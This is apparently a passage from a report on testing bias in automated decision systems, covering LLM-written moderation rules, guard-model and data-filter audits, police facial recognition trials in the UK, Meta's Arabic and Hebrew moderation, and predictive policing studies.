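The moderating model first applies the policy to up to 480 labelled posts. A stronger model then uses the results to write 10 to 12 rules. Exceptions come before violations, so that a post like "Happy Pride from one queer dad to all the others" is checked against the exception for friendly in-group language before any rule about slurs. Every rule also states when it does not apply. For example, the exception for in-group language doesn't cover a post that expresses hostility towards the group.

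The moderating model then classifies the posts again and cites the rule behind each decision, which lets the software count the mistakes that each rule fixes and the correct decisions that it spoils. Over the whole set:

change in accuracy = (mistakes fixed − correct decisions spoiled) ÷ number of posts

The software keeps a rule unchanged if the rule is at least 80% accurate, at least 80% of the changes it makes are improvements, and it doesn't increase false positives for the groups mentioned. The software drops useless or harmful rules, and the stronger model rewrites the rest.

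In the main test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sorted 500 HateXplain posts into hate speech, offensive speech and normal speech. Adding the rules to the policy fixed 79 mistakes and introduced 37 new ones, which raised accuracy from 60.2% to 68.6%. The test included 137 posts that mentioned one of eight groups and weren't hate speech. With the policy alone, the model called 56 of them hate speech, a false positive rate of 40.9%. With the rules added, it called 23 of them hate speech, or 16.8%. The rules also lowered the false positive rate of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which had played no part in creating them, from 54.7% to 26.3%.

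False positives fell from 31% to zero for posts mentioning gay people, but only from 61% to 35% for posts mentioning Black people. The model still produced false positives on seven of the 11 posts mentioning Jewish people.

The benefit to users also depends on what a platform does with offensive posts. In the training data, 23 posts that mentioned the tracked groups had been wrongly labelled as hate speech until the rules relabelled them, in every case as offensive. The exception for reclaimed and in-group language corrected none. A platform that deletes both hate speech and offensive posts would still delete all 23. The rules did help some harmless posts, though. When Badhe and Tiwari tried them on GLM-5.2 and another model, Gemma 4, the share of normal posts about these groups that the models wrongly labelled as hate speech or offensive fell by 10 to 15 percentage points.

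On SBIC, the false positive rate for the groups mentioned rose from 7.4% to 18.5%, while overall accuracy increased from 73% to 80%. The rise in false positives is only three more mistakes among 27 posts, so it could easily be due to chance. It could also be a real side effect of LEDGER's focus on rules for catching more implied hatred, which the model's main weakness on SBIC was missing. The software also penalises a set of rules only if the false positive rate rises by more than 10 percentage points, so it doesn't guarantee fairer results.

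These results don't contradict Chance and Chang's. A general definition gives a model little help with difficult cases, but rules based on its actual mistakes can correct some of those mistakes. If annotators have marked harmless African American English as offensive, though, LEDGER may learn a rule that repeats their error. A person could read that rule and object to it, which is harder with a bias hidden in a classifier's weights. A useful next test would be to learn rules from community members' labels and try those rules on new posts with reclaimed slurs.

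### Data filters and guard models

Similar software also decides what language models learn and say. Data filters remove unwanted text before a model trains on it, while guard models such as Llama Guard 3 check what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. In an audit of four filters and three guard models, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared how often they flagged sentences from the web that mentioned different groups. These are the guard models' rates for sentences that at least one filter had flagged:

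| Guard model | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These are flag rates, not error rates, so they don't establish bias by themselves. One of the filters, a list of sexual words, flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from differences in how much of the text was sexual.

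Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove them. They would have kept 91.3% of those the guard models flagged and 88.5% of those the filters flagged. One such sentence described one film character as a "baby dyke" and another as a drag queen. These percentages suggest serious over-moderation but probably exaggerate it, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students were also deciding what to remove from a dataset, not whether a sentence broke a platform's rules.

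If filters remove a lot of harmless writing about transgender people, the next generation of models will have fewer examples of it to learn from. A moderation system built on such a model might then misread transgender people's posts, although the audit didn't test this.

### From test sets to live traffic

A moderation service that does well on a test set can do poorly on a website where violations are rarer. On Civil Comments, where half the comments were hateful, about 92% of the flags from Amazon's service would have been right. If only 2.7% of posts were violations, as in the random sample from Bluesky, about 25% of its flags would be right with the same error rates.

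Error rates also vary with the text being moderated. Amazon's false positive rate was 7.5% on Civil Comments and 44.2% on HateXplain. A gardening forum and an immigration debate site would probably see very different rates. Neither could work out its own rate from the published figures, so each would need to label a sample of its users' posts.

Test sets also leave out much of what a moderator might use. The services in Hartmann and colleagues' audit judged each text without the conversation around it. On a real platform, a moderator might see from the thread that two people trading insults are old friends. Chance and Chang's annotators could assume that an author belonged to the group in question, but a platform often doesn't know this, and collecting data on users' race or sexuality to find out would create other dangers.

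The products change too, often without public notice. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their first two experiments after a few months and got consistent results, but most of the services gave little information about model versions. Developers can also train on public test sets, which would raise their scores without necessarily improving their products for users.

None of these audits tested a large platform's complete moderation system, including its thresholds, human reviewers and appeals. Such a test requires records of the posts and accounts that the platform acted on.

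## Tests of police facial recognition

Audits of hate speech software depend on labels that people can dispute. Facial recognition is easier to test in this respect, because two photographs either show the same person or do not. Testers who photograph volunteers know exactly which of the software's matches are wrong.

### How a face search works

A facial recognition search compares a probe image, which shows the person police want to identify, with a stored collection of faces called a gallery or, for live cameras, a watchlist. Software converts each face into a set of numbers, scores how similar each stored face is to the probe, and returns those that score above a threshold as a candidate list. An officer then decides whether any candidate is the person in the probe image.

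In a retrospective search, an officer submits a still image, such as one from a doorbell camera, after an incident. British forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of its software. In live facial recognition, cameras scan everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with a watchlist, often of a few thousand people. The software returns at most one match per passer-by, and officers may stop that person on the spot.

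With live cameras, a false match mainly puts innocent passers-by at risk. In a retrospective search, the main risk is to people whose old custody photographs resemble the probe image, even though they may have been nowhere near the incident.

Testers use two rates:

- The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person. Subtracting it from 100% gives the false negative rate.
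- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return somebody anyway.

The second rate depends on the size of the database. If each comparison with a stranger's face has a small probability f of producing a false match, and the comparisons are independent, then for a database of N faces:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)^N ≈ Nf

The approximation holds while Nf is small, so a watchlist ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts at the same threshold.

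### Early studies

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) made bias in face software widely known. They tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found the most errors for darker-skinned women. Police searches match faces to identities, which is a different task, so these error rates don't apply to them directly.

The study prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to measure demographic differences in face matching, according to Biometric Update's article *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In 2019, NIST reported that many algorithms wrongly matched pairs of Asian or Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as pairs of white faces, though the gap varied greatly between algorithms.

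Accuracy has improved since then. The top 16 algorithms in NIST's rankings all have false negative rates below 1% when false positives are held at 0.3%, according to Policing Insight. But these are overall rates, and the rates for particular groups can differ.

### The Police National Database

The UK's National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement, tested the database's software for the Home Office, the interior ministry. Cognitec, the company that made the software, had released that version in 2020 and updated it several times since. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the Home Office published in December 2025, gives the results.

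The test used 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, recruited from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. Of these, 168 described themselves as white, 111 as Black, 98 as Asian and 24 as of mixed or other ethnicity. The laboratory added their photographs to almost 180,000 real custody photographs, with about 30,000 of each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white). It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photographs were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photographs had been left out.

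With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without one, it also returns candidates when the person isn't in the database, and all of them are wrong. The table shows the results with thresholds.

| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
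| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black volunteers was more than 100 times the rate for white volunteers. That ratio is unreliable because the white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, which suggests that only one white volunteer had any false matches. There is clearly a gap, though, because even at 0.70, where false matches were common for everyone, the rate for Black volunteers was more than four times as high. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 reduced the ratio between the groups' rates but widened the difference from about 5 percentage points to 39, so reporting only one of these measures can mislead.

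The rate for Black volunteers also differed greatly between women and men, which separate checks by race and by gender would not have shown. At 0.80, it was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, well below the 5.3% for Asian men.

At the strictest threshold, 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but it missed Black volunteers most often. It found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of white volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers. Police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, so a missed match doesn't always benefit the person being searched for.

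The laboratory then estimated who would appear as the top false candidate if the people police searched for had the same mix of race and sex as those they arrest. White men made up 69% of the arrests it used but 29% of the false candidates at a threshold of 0.70. Black women made up 1% of the arrests and 9% of the false candidates. Part of this shift arises because the test database contained as many Black women as white men, which the real database almost certainly does not.

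The real database is also about 100 times as large, so false matches should be much more common there at the same threshold. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, unlike a lot of CCTV footage. The test is strong evidence that the software treats groups differently, but its percentages are a poor guide to how often real searches go wrong.

### The Home Office's response

The Home Office said that the setting police use finds the right person in over 99% of searches, and that the software is more likely to incorrectly return people from some groups at this setting "in a limited set of circumstances". In the laboratory's table, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that success rate, and the gaps between groups are large at those thresholds. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police had lobbied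 to keep using a biased setting because a more accurate one produced fewer suspects.

The Home Office's main defence is that people check every match. A trained operator reviews the candidates, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and police must look for other evidence before acting. These checks should catch many errors, but the laboratory didn't test them. They are also difficult, because the software has already picked out the most similar faces from millions. A Policing Insight article broadly favourable to the technology notes that people make far more mistakes than algorithms at this sort of task.

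DIGIT reported that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee local forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". A few months later, journalists revealed that a retrospective search had contributed to a wrongful arrest.

In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm from Idemia, which had settings with no significant demographic variation, and planned to try it in police work early in 2026. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test describes the algorithm as intended for a new national face-matching service. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the existing system, and expected the inspection to begin by the end of March 2026. The new algorithm's good test result doesn't establish which threshold police will choose.

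### Two tests of the same live cameras

Essex Police, a force east of London, began regular use of live facial recognition in August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. At first it had little independent evidence about the software. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, critics said the force's equality assessment relied on tests of other algorithms and that NIST had no information to support Corsight's claims of low bias. The assessment also took a recommended threshold from a test of software by another company, NEC. Each algorithm has its own scoring scale, so a threshold that is fair for one may be unfair for another.

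The force then commissioned two studies. For the first, Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past police cameras in Chelmsford during real deployments. At the force's threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It recognised men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others.

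The second study was the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The laboratory ran the software on 2022 video of its 401 volunteers, who had each walked past police cameras in London or Cardiff about ten times. At the same threshold of 55, the software recognised 89% of them. The rate was 94.3% for Black men and 86.5% for white men, but the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups.

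It isn't clear why one study found a recognition rate of 51% and the other 89%. The laboratory tested in favourable conditions, with watchlist photographs taken on the same day as the video, sunny weather, and volunteers who were told not to look down at their phones. The county's Data Ethics Committee (2025) told the force not to ignore either study and to ask both teams why their results differed.

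The two findings on ethnicity conflict less than they seem to. The laboratory compared six combinations of ethnicity and gender and got a p-value of 0.15, so chance alone would produce differences this large about 15% of the time. The gap between Black and white men, however, was 7.8 percentage points. By a rough calculation from the published figures, that is about three times its standard error, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 0.2% of the time. Picking the most extreme of 15 possible pairs exaggerates the significance, but multiplying by 15 to allow for this still gives only about 3%. Some of the gap arose because more Black volunteers came on the day when the system worked best for everyone. The laboratory's overall test can fairly be described as "not statistically significant", but it is not good evidence that the software recognises Black and white men equally well.

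One underlying difference could even produce both results. Suppose that similarity scores for correct matches follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that Black participants score 3 points higher on average. In poor conditions, where the system recognises 50% of other participants, it would recognise 62% of Black ones. In good conditions, where it recognises 89% of the others, it would recognise 94% of Black ones. The gap falls from 12 points to 5, and a study of the same size would be less likely to detect it. (These figures are illustrative.)

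### Why more correct matches can be unfair

Recognising Black people more accurately is a form of bias here because police are looking for everyone on a watchlist, and anyone the cameras miss walks on. With the laboratory's figures, the cameras would miss about 6 of every 100 wanted Black men who walked past and about 14 of every 100 wanted white men. Two men wanted for the same offence would face different chances of arrest because of their race. As Bland told Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, an offender who passes the cameras is more likely to be identified if he is Black.

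Better software could reduce the disparity by finding more people from other groups. Making the software worse for Black people would also reduce it, but a defender of the cameras could reasonably object that nobody has a right to escape a lawful arrest and that catching fewer Black offenders would make nobody safer. The watchlists also include missing people, who benefit from being recognized, so white missing people may be losing out.

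The disparity matters more if Black people are already overrepresented on the watchlist. According to its *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), Essex Police doesn't routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, because it selects people using crime data and intelligence. As with arrest records, using these sources doesn't guarantee that the list is unbiased.

### How little a few false matches can prove

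The Cambridge trial produced only six false matches. Four of them involved Black participants, who accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations (23.8%). The researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this imbalance but called it "suggestive rather than conclusive", as quoted in Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*.

Their caution was right. If false matches were equally likely for everyone, the chance that at least four of six would involve Black participants is:

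15 × 0.238⁴ × 0.762² + 6 × 0.238⁵ × 0.762 + 0.238⁶ ≈ 3%

If just one of those four had involved someone else, the corresponding figure would be 15%, and few people would see evidence of bias.

The calculation also assumes that the six matches were independent, but the actors walked past repeatedly, and someone who looks like a person on the watchlist can set off an alert every time. This seems to have happened in the laboratory's test. Three volunteers set off all seven false alerts at threshold 55, and the published rates imply that one Black woman set off five of them. The laboratory concluded that there were too few false alerts at that threshold to reveal a difference between groups.

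At a threshold of 50, the system produced 21 false alerts, and the differences between groups were significant. With a watchlist of 180,000, the false positive rate was 2.67% for Black women and zero for white volunteers. For a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory scaled the rate for Black women down to about 1 in 375 and judged the system inequitable, because national police guidance suggests a limit of 1 in 1,000. For a watchlist of 1,800, the scaled rate was about 1 in 3,700, and the laboratory judged the system equitable. The ratio between the groups is the same in both cases, so the standard allows one group to account for nearly all the false alerts as long as there are few enough of them.

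### The pause and the return of the cameras

Essex Police last used the cameras on 26 August 2025 before pausing their use. The public learned of the pause the following March from an audit by the data protection regulator. The force says it stopped because of the Cambridge results, asked its supplier to improve the software, and waited for the laboratory's findings.

Essex Police said the Cambridge study suggested a threshold below 55, but the force kept 55 after consulting the police's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor. He advised that lowering it to 51 would raise correct identifications by 1.7 percentage points, which was not necessarily worth a rise of 0.23 points in false alarms. The false alarm figure appears to come from the laboratory's watchlist of 180,000. Essex's watchlists in 2026 contained around 2,300 people, and at that size the increase would be only about three false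 alerts per 100,000 passers-by. This weakens the case against a lower threshold. However, a lower threshold might not make the system much fairer, since going from 55 to 50 in the laboratory's test narrowed the gap between Black and white men only from about 8 points to 7.

Essex Police resumed deployments in April 2026. By the summer, the force had scanned 353,000 faces in 22 deployments, with 173 alerts, 57 arrests and no false matches, according to a company announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. Before the pause, it had recorded four false alerts among about 2.6 million faces, according to its *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026). The force blamed the false alerts on poor watchlist photographs and now rejects images in which the face is too small.

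This is a better record than expected from the laboratory's figures. At threshold 55, a watchlist of 2,300 should produce about eight false alerts per 353,000 faces. One possible explanation is that most passers-by were white, since no white volunteer set off a false alert at that threshold. Another is that street conditions lower the scores of both true and false matches, which would also fit the low recognition rate in the Cambridge trial. Some errors may also have gone unnoticed, because officers didn't intervene after 30 of the 173 alerts.

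The force also reviewed its past deployments and found no sign of a demographic disparity after an alert, intervention or arrest. But the disparity that led to the pause arises before any alert, when the cameras fail to recognise someone, and deployment records don't include the people the system missed. If the supplier has changed the software Essex now uses, the force would need another trial with volunteers to find out whether the gap has closed. The ethics committee had recommended a plan for regular testing.

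## Records from moderation and predictive policing in use

Online platforms' records cover much that a test set leaves out, such as the thresholds actually used, reviewer fatigue, appeals and sudden surges in posts. But like Essex Police's deployment records, they mostly omit what the system missed, so nobody knows how many violations each group wrote.

A removal rate therefore has several possible explanations. If p is a group's base rate, FNR its false negative rate and FPR its false positive rate, then:

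share of posts removed = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

A platform could remove 10% of a group's posts because 10% break the rules and its system makes no mistakes. It could also remove 10% if only 2% break the rules and the system catches all of those but also removes 8.2% of the permitted posts.

A company can learn much more by rechecking a sample of its removals. Suppose it removes 1% of a group's posts, and careful reviewers find that a tenth of those removals were wrong. Wrong removals then make up 0.1% of the group's posts. Even if 5% of the group's posts broke the rules, the false positive rate would be only slightly higher, at 0.105%. So a company can measure over-moderation of each group fairly well without knowing the base rate, provided the reviewers judge correctly. It can't measure under-moderation this way, because the missed violations are among the posts it left up.

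### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to violence, including Hamas rocket attacks on Israel and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. Civil society groups wrote to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian speech and a rise in antisemitic posts. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommended an independent examination of whether the company had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias.

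BSR, a sustainability consultancy commissioned by Meta, published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* in September 2022. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by its decisions, read individual cases, and analysed internal data on enforcement in Arabic and Hebrew. It published almost none of the numbers because it judged that the data did not meet the standard for formal disclosure. Outsiders therefore know the direction of the differences BSR found, but not their size.

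Meta over-moderated Arabic speakers more than Hebrew speakers per user, after an adjustment for the number of speakers of each language in Israel and Palestine. It also proactively detected potential violations at a significantly higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. BSR attributed much of this gap to Meta's rules on terrorist organisations, which incorporate US legal obligations, and to the company having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew.

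Meta under-moderated Hebrew posts more, largely because of the missing classifier and because it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the preceding weeks. It also made errors in the other direction, wrongly restricting some Israeli accounts and leaving up some praise of Hamas and some incitement against Israelis.

BSR made its comparison per user. The number of permitted posts that an average user loses is the number they write multiplied by the false positive rate, so if Arabic speakers posted twice as often about the conflict, they could lose twice as many permitted posts at the same false positive rate. BSR also had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules. Its comparison is good evidence that Arabic speakers lost more, but weaker evidence that the system was less accurate on each Arabic post.

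The evidence for lower accuracy in Arabic comes mainly from how the system worked. Meta may not have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. The Arabic classifiers were trained on reviewers' decisions, so they probably learned some of the reviewers' mistakes. Palestinian Arabic is also less common than other dialects. Hebrew is more standardised, and its reviewers were very likely to know the context. BSR thought the classifiers were probably worse at Palestinian Arabic and recommended that Meta investigate.

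These weaknesses did more harm during the crisis. On peak days, the number of cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language. Users whose posts Meta wrongly removed also received strikes that made their accounts less visible. The strikes stayed in place if the users didn't appeal.

One of the most visible errors came from a hashtag blocklist, not a classifier. A worker in Meta's outsourced services copied terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade and added #AlAqsa to the blocklist, which hid the hashtag from search results. People were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered during prayers on 7 May. Users reported the block on 11 May, and Meta explained the error the next day. Someone had to check the blocklist to catch this error, because testing the classifier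 before launch could not have revealed it.

BSR looked for intentional bias and identified none, either at Meta as a whole or among individual employees, but it did identify several instances of unintentional bias. For example, US terrorist designations focus disproportionately on people and groups that identify as Muslim, and one designated group, Hamas, governed Gaza. Meta's rule against praising such groups had no exception for their work in government. Although the rule named no ethnic group, it had a disparate impact. A Palestinian who praised Hamas for repairing a road could receive one of Meta's harsher penalties, while an Israeli could praise the Israeli government for the same thing.

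The finding on intent deserves some weight because BSR could see internal material and interview staff. However, Meta commissioned the review and supplied much of the evidence, and BSR stated that its work was not an audit.

### What Meta changed

In *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact* (2022), Meta's director of human rights, Sissons, committed the company to implementing 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations and partly implementing four. Meta would assess whether another six were feasible, and it declined one. By then it had launched a Hebrew hostile speech classifier and made expert teams responsible for approving blocked terms associated with dangerous organisations.

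In a later update, Meta (2024) listed 10 recommendations as complete and five as still in progress at the end of June 2024. It had replaced its ban on "praise" of dangerous organisations with a narrower ban on "glorification", and it allowed more political discussion of them, such as in relation to elections and peace agreements. Three years after the crisis, it was still working on sending Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect, although its own assessment had found that this would make moderation of the most severe content more precise. It also still had no way to track hate speech by the group it attacks, so it could not say how common antisemitic or anti-Arab posts were.

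Meta marked the recommendation about posts that glorify violence "complete" after a review that left most of the relevant policy unchanged. The update shows that Meta did a good deal of work, but it contains no error rates for Arabic or Hebrew and does not show whether Meta now removes fewer permitted posts by Palestinians.

### What users report

Researchers without access to a platform's records can ask its users about moderation. For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed 909 American adults through a company that pays people to answer questionnaires. They asked whether a social media site had removed the person's content or account in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with".

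| Groups compared | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender and cisgender | 46% and 26% | 19% and 10% |
| Conservative and moderate | 34% and 25% | 21% and 10% |
| Black and white | No significant difference | 16% and 10% |

The gaps given as percentages were statistically significant after adjusting for age, income, education and other traits. The paper describes the evidence on race as weaker than some of its other evidence, but its published figures imply a p-value below 0.001 for Black users' accounts. The gap in content removals between conservatives and moderates is the least certain of the five.

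The survey supports the complaints of conservative, transgender and Black users that they lose more posts, but it doesn't show which group lost more posts wrongly. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people in each of two groups report a removal they disagreed with. If 250 of the 300 in the first group had broken the rules, but only 100 of the 300 in the second, then the platform wrongly removed posts from 50 people in the first group and 200 in the second, even though both groups complained equally often and might be sincere.

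Haimson and colleagues analysed longer answers from 207 conservative, transgender or Black users who had lost content or an account. These are the shares of each group who described certain kinds of removal. Some people belonged to more than one group.

| Removed content | Conservative (70) | Transgender (66) | Black (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | 24% | 23% | 21% |
| Clearly false information | 20% | 3% | 3% |
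| Adult content that broke the rules | 14% | 5% | 11% |
| Removed as adult, but within the rules | 3% | 21% | 8% |
| About racism or racial justice | 1% | 6% | 11% |

One transgender user shared a link to an educational blog about genital surgery, a context in which Facebook allowed nudity. A conservative user posted that he hated LGBT people, and he thought the removal was wrong because his statement was "just truth". Haimson and colleagues concluded that sites often removed conservatives' posts for breaking the rules, while transgender and Black users more often lost posts that followed the rules or fell into grey areas.

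That is probably right about many of the cases, but the evidence is limited. The researchers never saw the posts and judged them from users' descriptions, which may leave out whatever made a post objectionable. Some judgments were also debatable. One conservative lost a post predicting that 2% of children would catch Covid when schools reopened, a forecast people could reasonably dispute. All four researchers disclosed that they were politically liberal. Political content, the most common category, was about equally frequent in all three groups, and the researchers did not judge whether the sites had been right to remove it.

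The sampling also made a false positive more likely, because the researchers recruited more conservatives partly in response to early results that suggested a difference. Surveys miss penalties that users can't see. According to BSR, Meta told users when it made their accounts harder to find in searches, but not when it placed their posts lower in feeds.

### Meta's automation in 2026

Since those studies, Meta has automated much more of its moderation. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. In an early test on adult sexual solicitation, the AI caught twice as many violations as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that about half of Meta's reviews were automated by June, and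 that the company aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year.

Meta's new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the older ones covered about 80 languages. This could help people whose languages Meta had neglected. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to switch to an AI system only after it consistently outperforms existing methods. For a language that previously had hardly any moderation, a system could meet that standard and still make several times as many mistakes as it does in English. Meta says it evaluates the models' fairness, but the document gives no results for any group or language.

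Employees are less confident. Some told the *Guardian* that the AI struggles with nuance, especially outside English, and described "skeleton teams" with as little as half their former staff. Harrison Dupré reports their complaint that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. APC, a network of civil society organisations, warns in *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that cuts to Meta's safety teams could be especially dangerous in countries where online abuse has previously led to offline persecution. These concerns are informed, but they aren't supported by error rates.

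Meta's average of 13% fewer mistakes than humans could include a large rise in some languages. Suppose 80% of the human reviewers' mistakes were in major languages, and the AI reduced those by a quarter. Mistakes in all other languages could then rise by 35%, and the total would still fall by 13%. Meta's statement also leaves out how many languages the test covered and whether the humans and the AI judged the same posts.

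Some cases from the autumn elections show gaps in the records. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting its posts and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. It cited comments calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner", which Meta's automatic translation had changed to "future president". Wallace reports that Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. Brazil's electoral prosecutors replied that the errors varied by candidate. Bolsonaro's campaign then said that Meta had treated it unfairly too.

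Brazil's electoral court found Meta's first response insufficient and gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. Meta's explanation that the cause was a technical error would not rule out bias even if it were completely true, because a technical error can affect one side more often. Complaints from both campaigns do not show that the errors were balanced either. Showing that would require the number of wrongful restrictions for each candidate and how much each had posted.

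In the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings protest coalition for about 90 minutes during a national day of action on 17 October. Meta first attributed the suspension to unusually high activity. The next day, it attributed it to its security systems detecting an AI tool that was reading profiles and posts. The suspension came at the height of the day of action, but an error that short would hardly change a quarterly average.

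### What Meta publishes by group

In late 2025, Meta began publishing the precision of its content removals, which is the share that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, the averages were about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

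Roughly one in 11 or 12 of Meta's removals was a mistake. Meta adds that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. But people make hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, and an error rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion posts.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that, to estimate precision, staff relabel samples of removed content in several languages. Two people may label an item, with a third to break ties. Such sampling could reveal over-moderation by group, but Meta combines the results into one global estimate for each platform. A precision of 92% could mean 95% in languages that account for four-fifths of removals and 80% in the rest. One in five removals would then be wrong for speakers of the second set of languages, compared with one in 20 for everyone else.

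The averages can also hide changes over time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025. It doesn't identify whose posts the bug affected.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* also breaks its figures down by type of violation. For hateful conduct, it covers how common violations were, how many posts Meta acted on, how many it found before users reported them, and how many it restored, including after appeals. A rise in restored posts could mean that Meta made more mistakes or that it corrected more of them. None of these figures shows whether Muslims, Jews or gay people had more permitted posts removed, or received less protection from abuse.

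The European Union's Digital Services Act goes somewhat further by requiring very large platforms to report indicators of their automated systems' accuracy for each official EU language. Meta (2025) files reports on Facebook under the Act. These figures can help compare accuracy in Polish and French, for example. But the Act does not require figures for Arabic, Hebrew or Amharic, which are not official EU languages, and a figure for English would not separate African American English from other dialects.

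### Forecasts that follow the records

Predictive policing has the same problem with unknown base rates, because police records count only the crimes that officers found or residents reported. Kristian Lum and William Isaac tried to address this in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They applied a published version of PredPol's forecasting algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated the number of drug users in each part of the city by combining a national health survey with a model of Oakland's population.

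Drug users were estimated to live all over the city, but recorded drug crimes were concentrated in a few poorer and mostly non-white neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those neighbourhoods, exposing Black residents to the extra policing at about twice the rate of white residents, even though the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. Ensign and colleagues later used these data to simulate runaway feedback.

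The study was a simulation, and no officers patrolled based on its forecasts. The survey also measured drug use, while police may be more concerned with street dealing, which could actually be more concentrated. Police forces used PredPol mainly for crimes that victims tend to report, such as burglary and car theft. The study is strong evidence of what the algorithm does with skewed records, but much weaker evidence of how skewed burglary records are.

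P. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler tested crime forecasts on real patrols in Los Angeles and reported the results in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). Officers in three police divisions received maps of likely crime locations, which an algorithm chose on randomly selected days and human crime analysts chose on the others. The proportion of arrests from each ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two conditions. More arrests took place at the algorithm's locations than at the analysts', but the algorithm's locations also had more crime, and after adjusting for this the arrest rate there was lower or unchanged.

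Random assignment makes this good evidence about the effect of replacing the analysts with the algorithm. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, which is a reason to want an independent replication but not to dismiss the result. The larger limitation is that the analysts also relied on police records, so if the records were biased, both sets of maps could have been equally biased. The trial also couldn't detect long-term feedback, because patrols from both kinds of day added to the same records.

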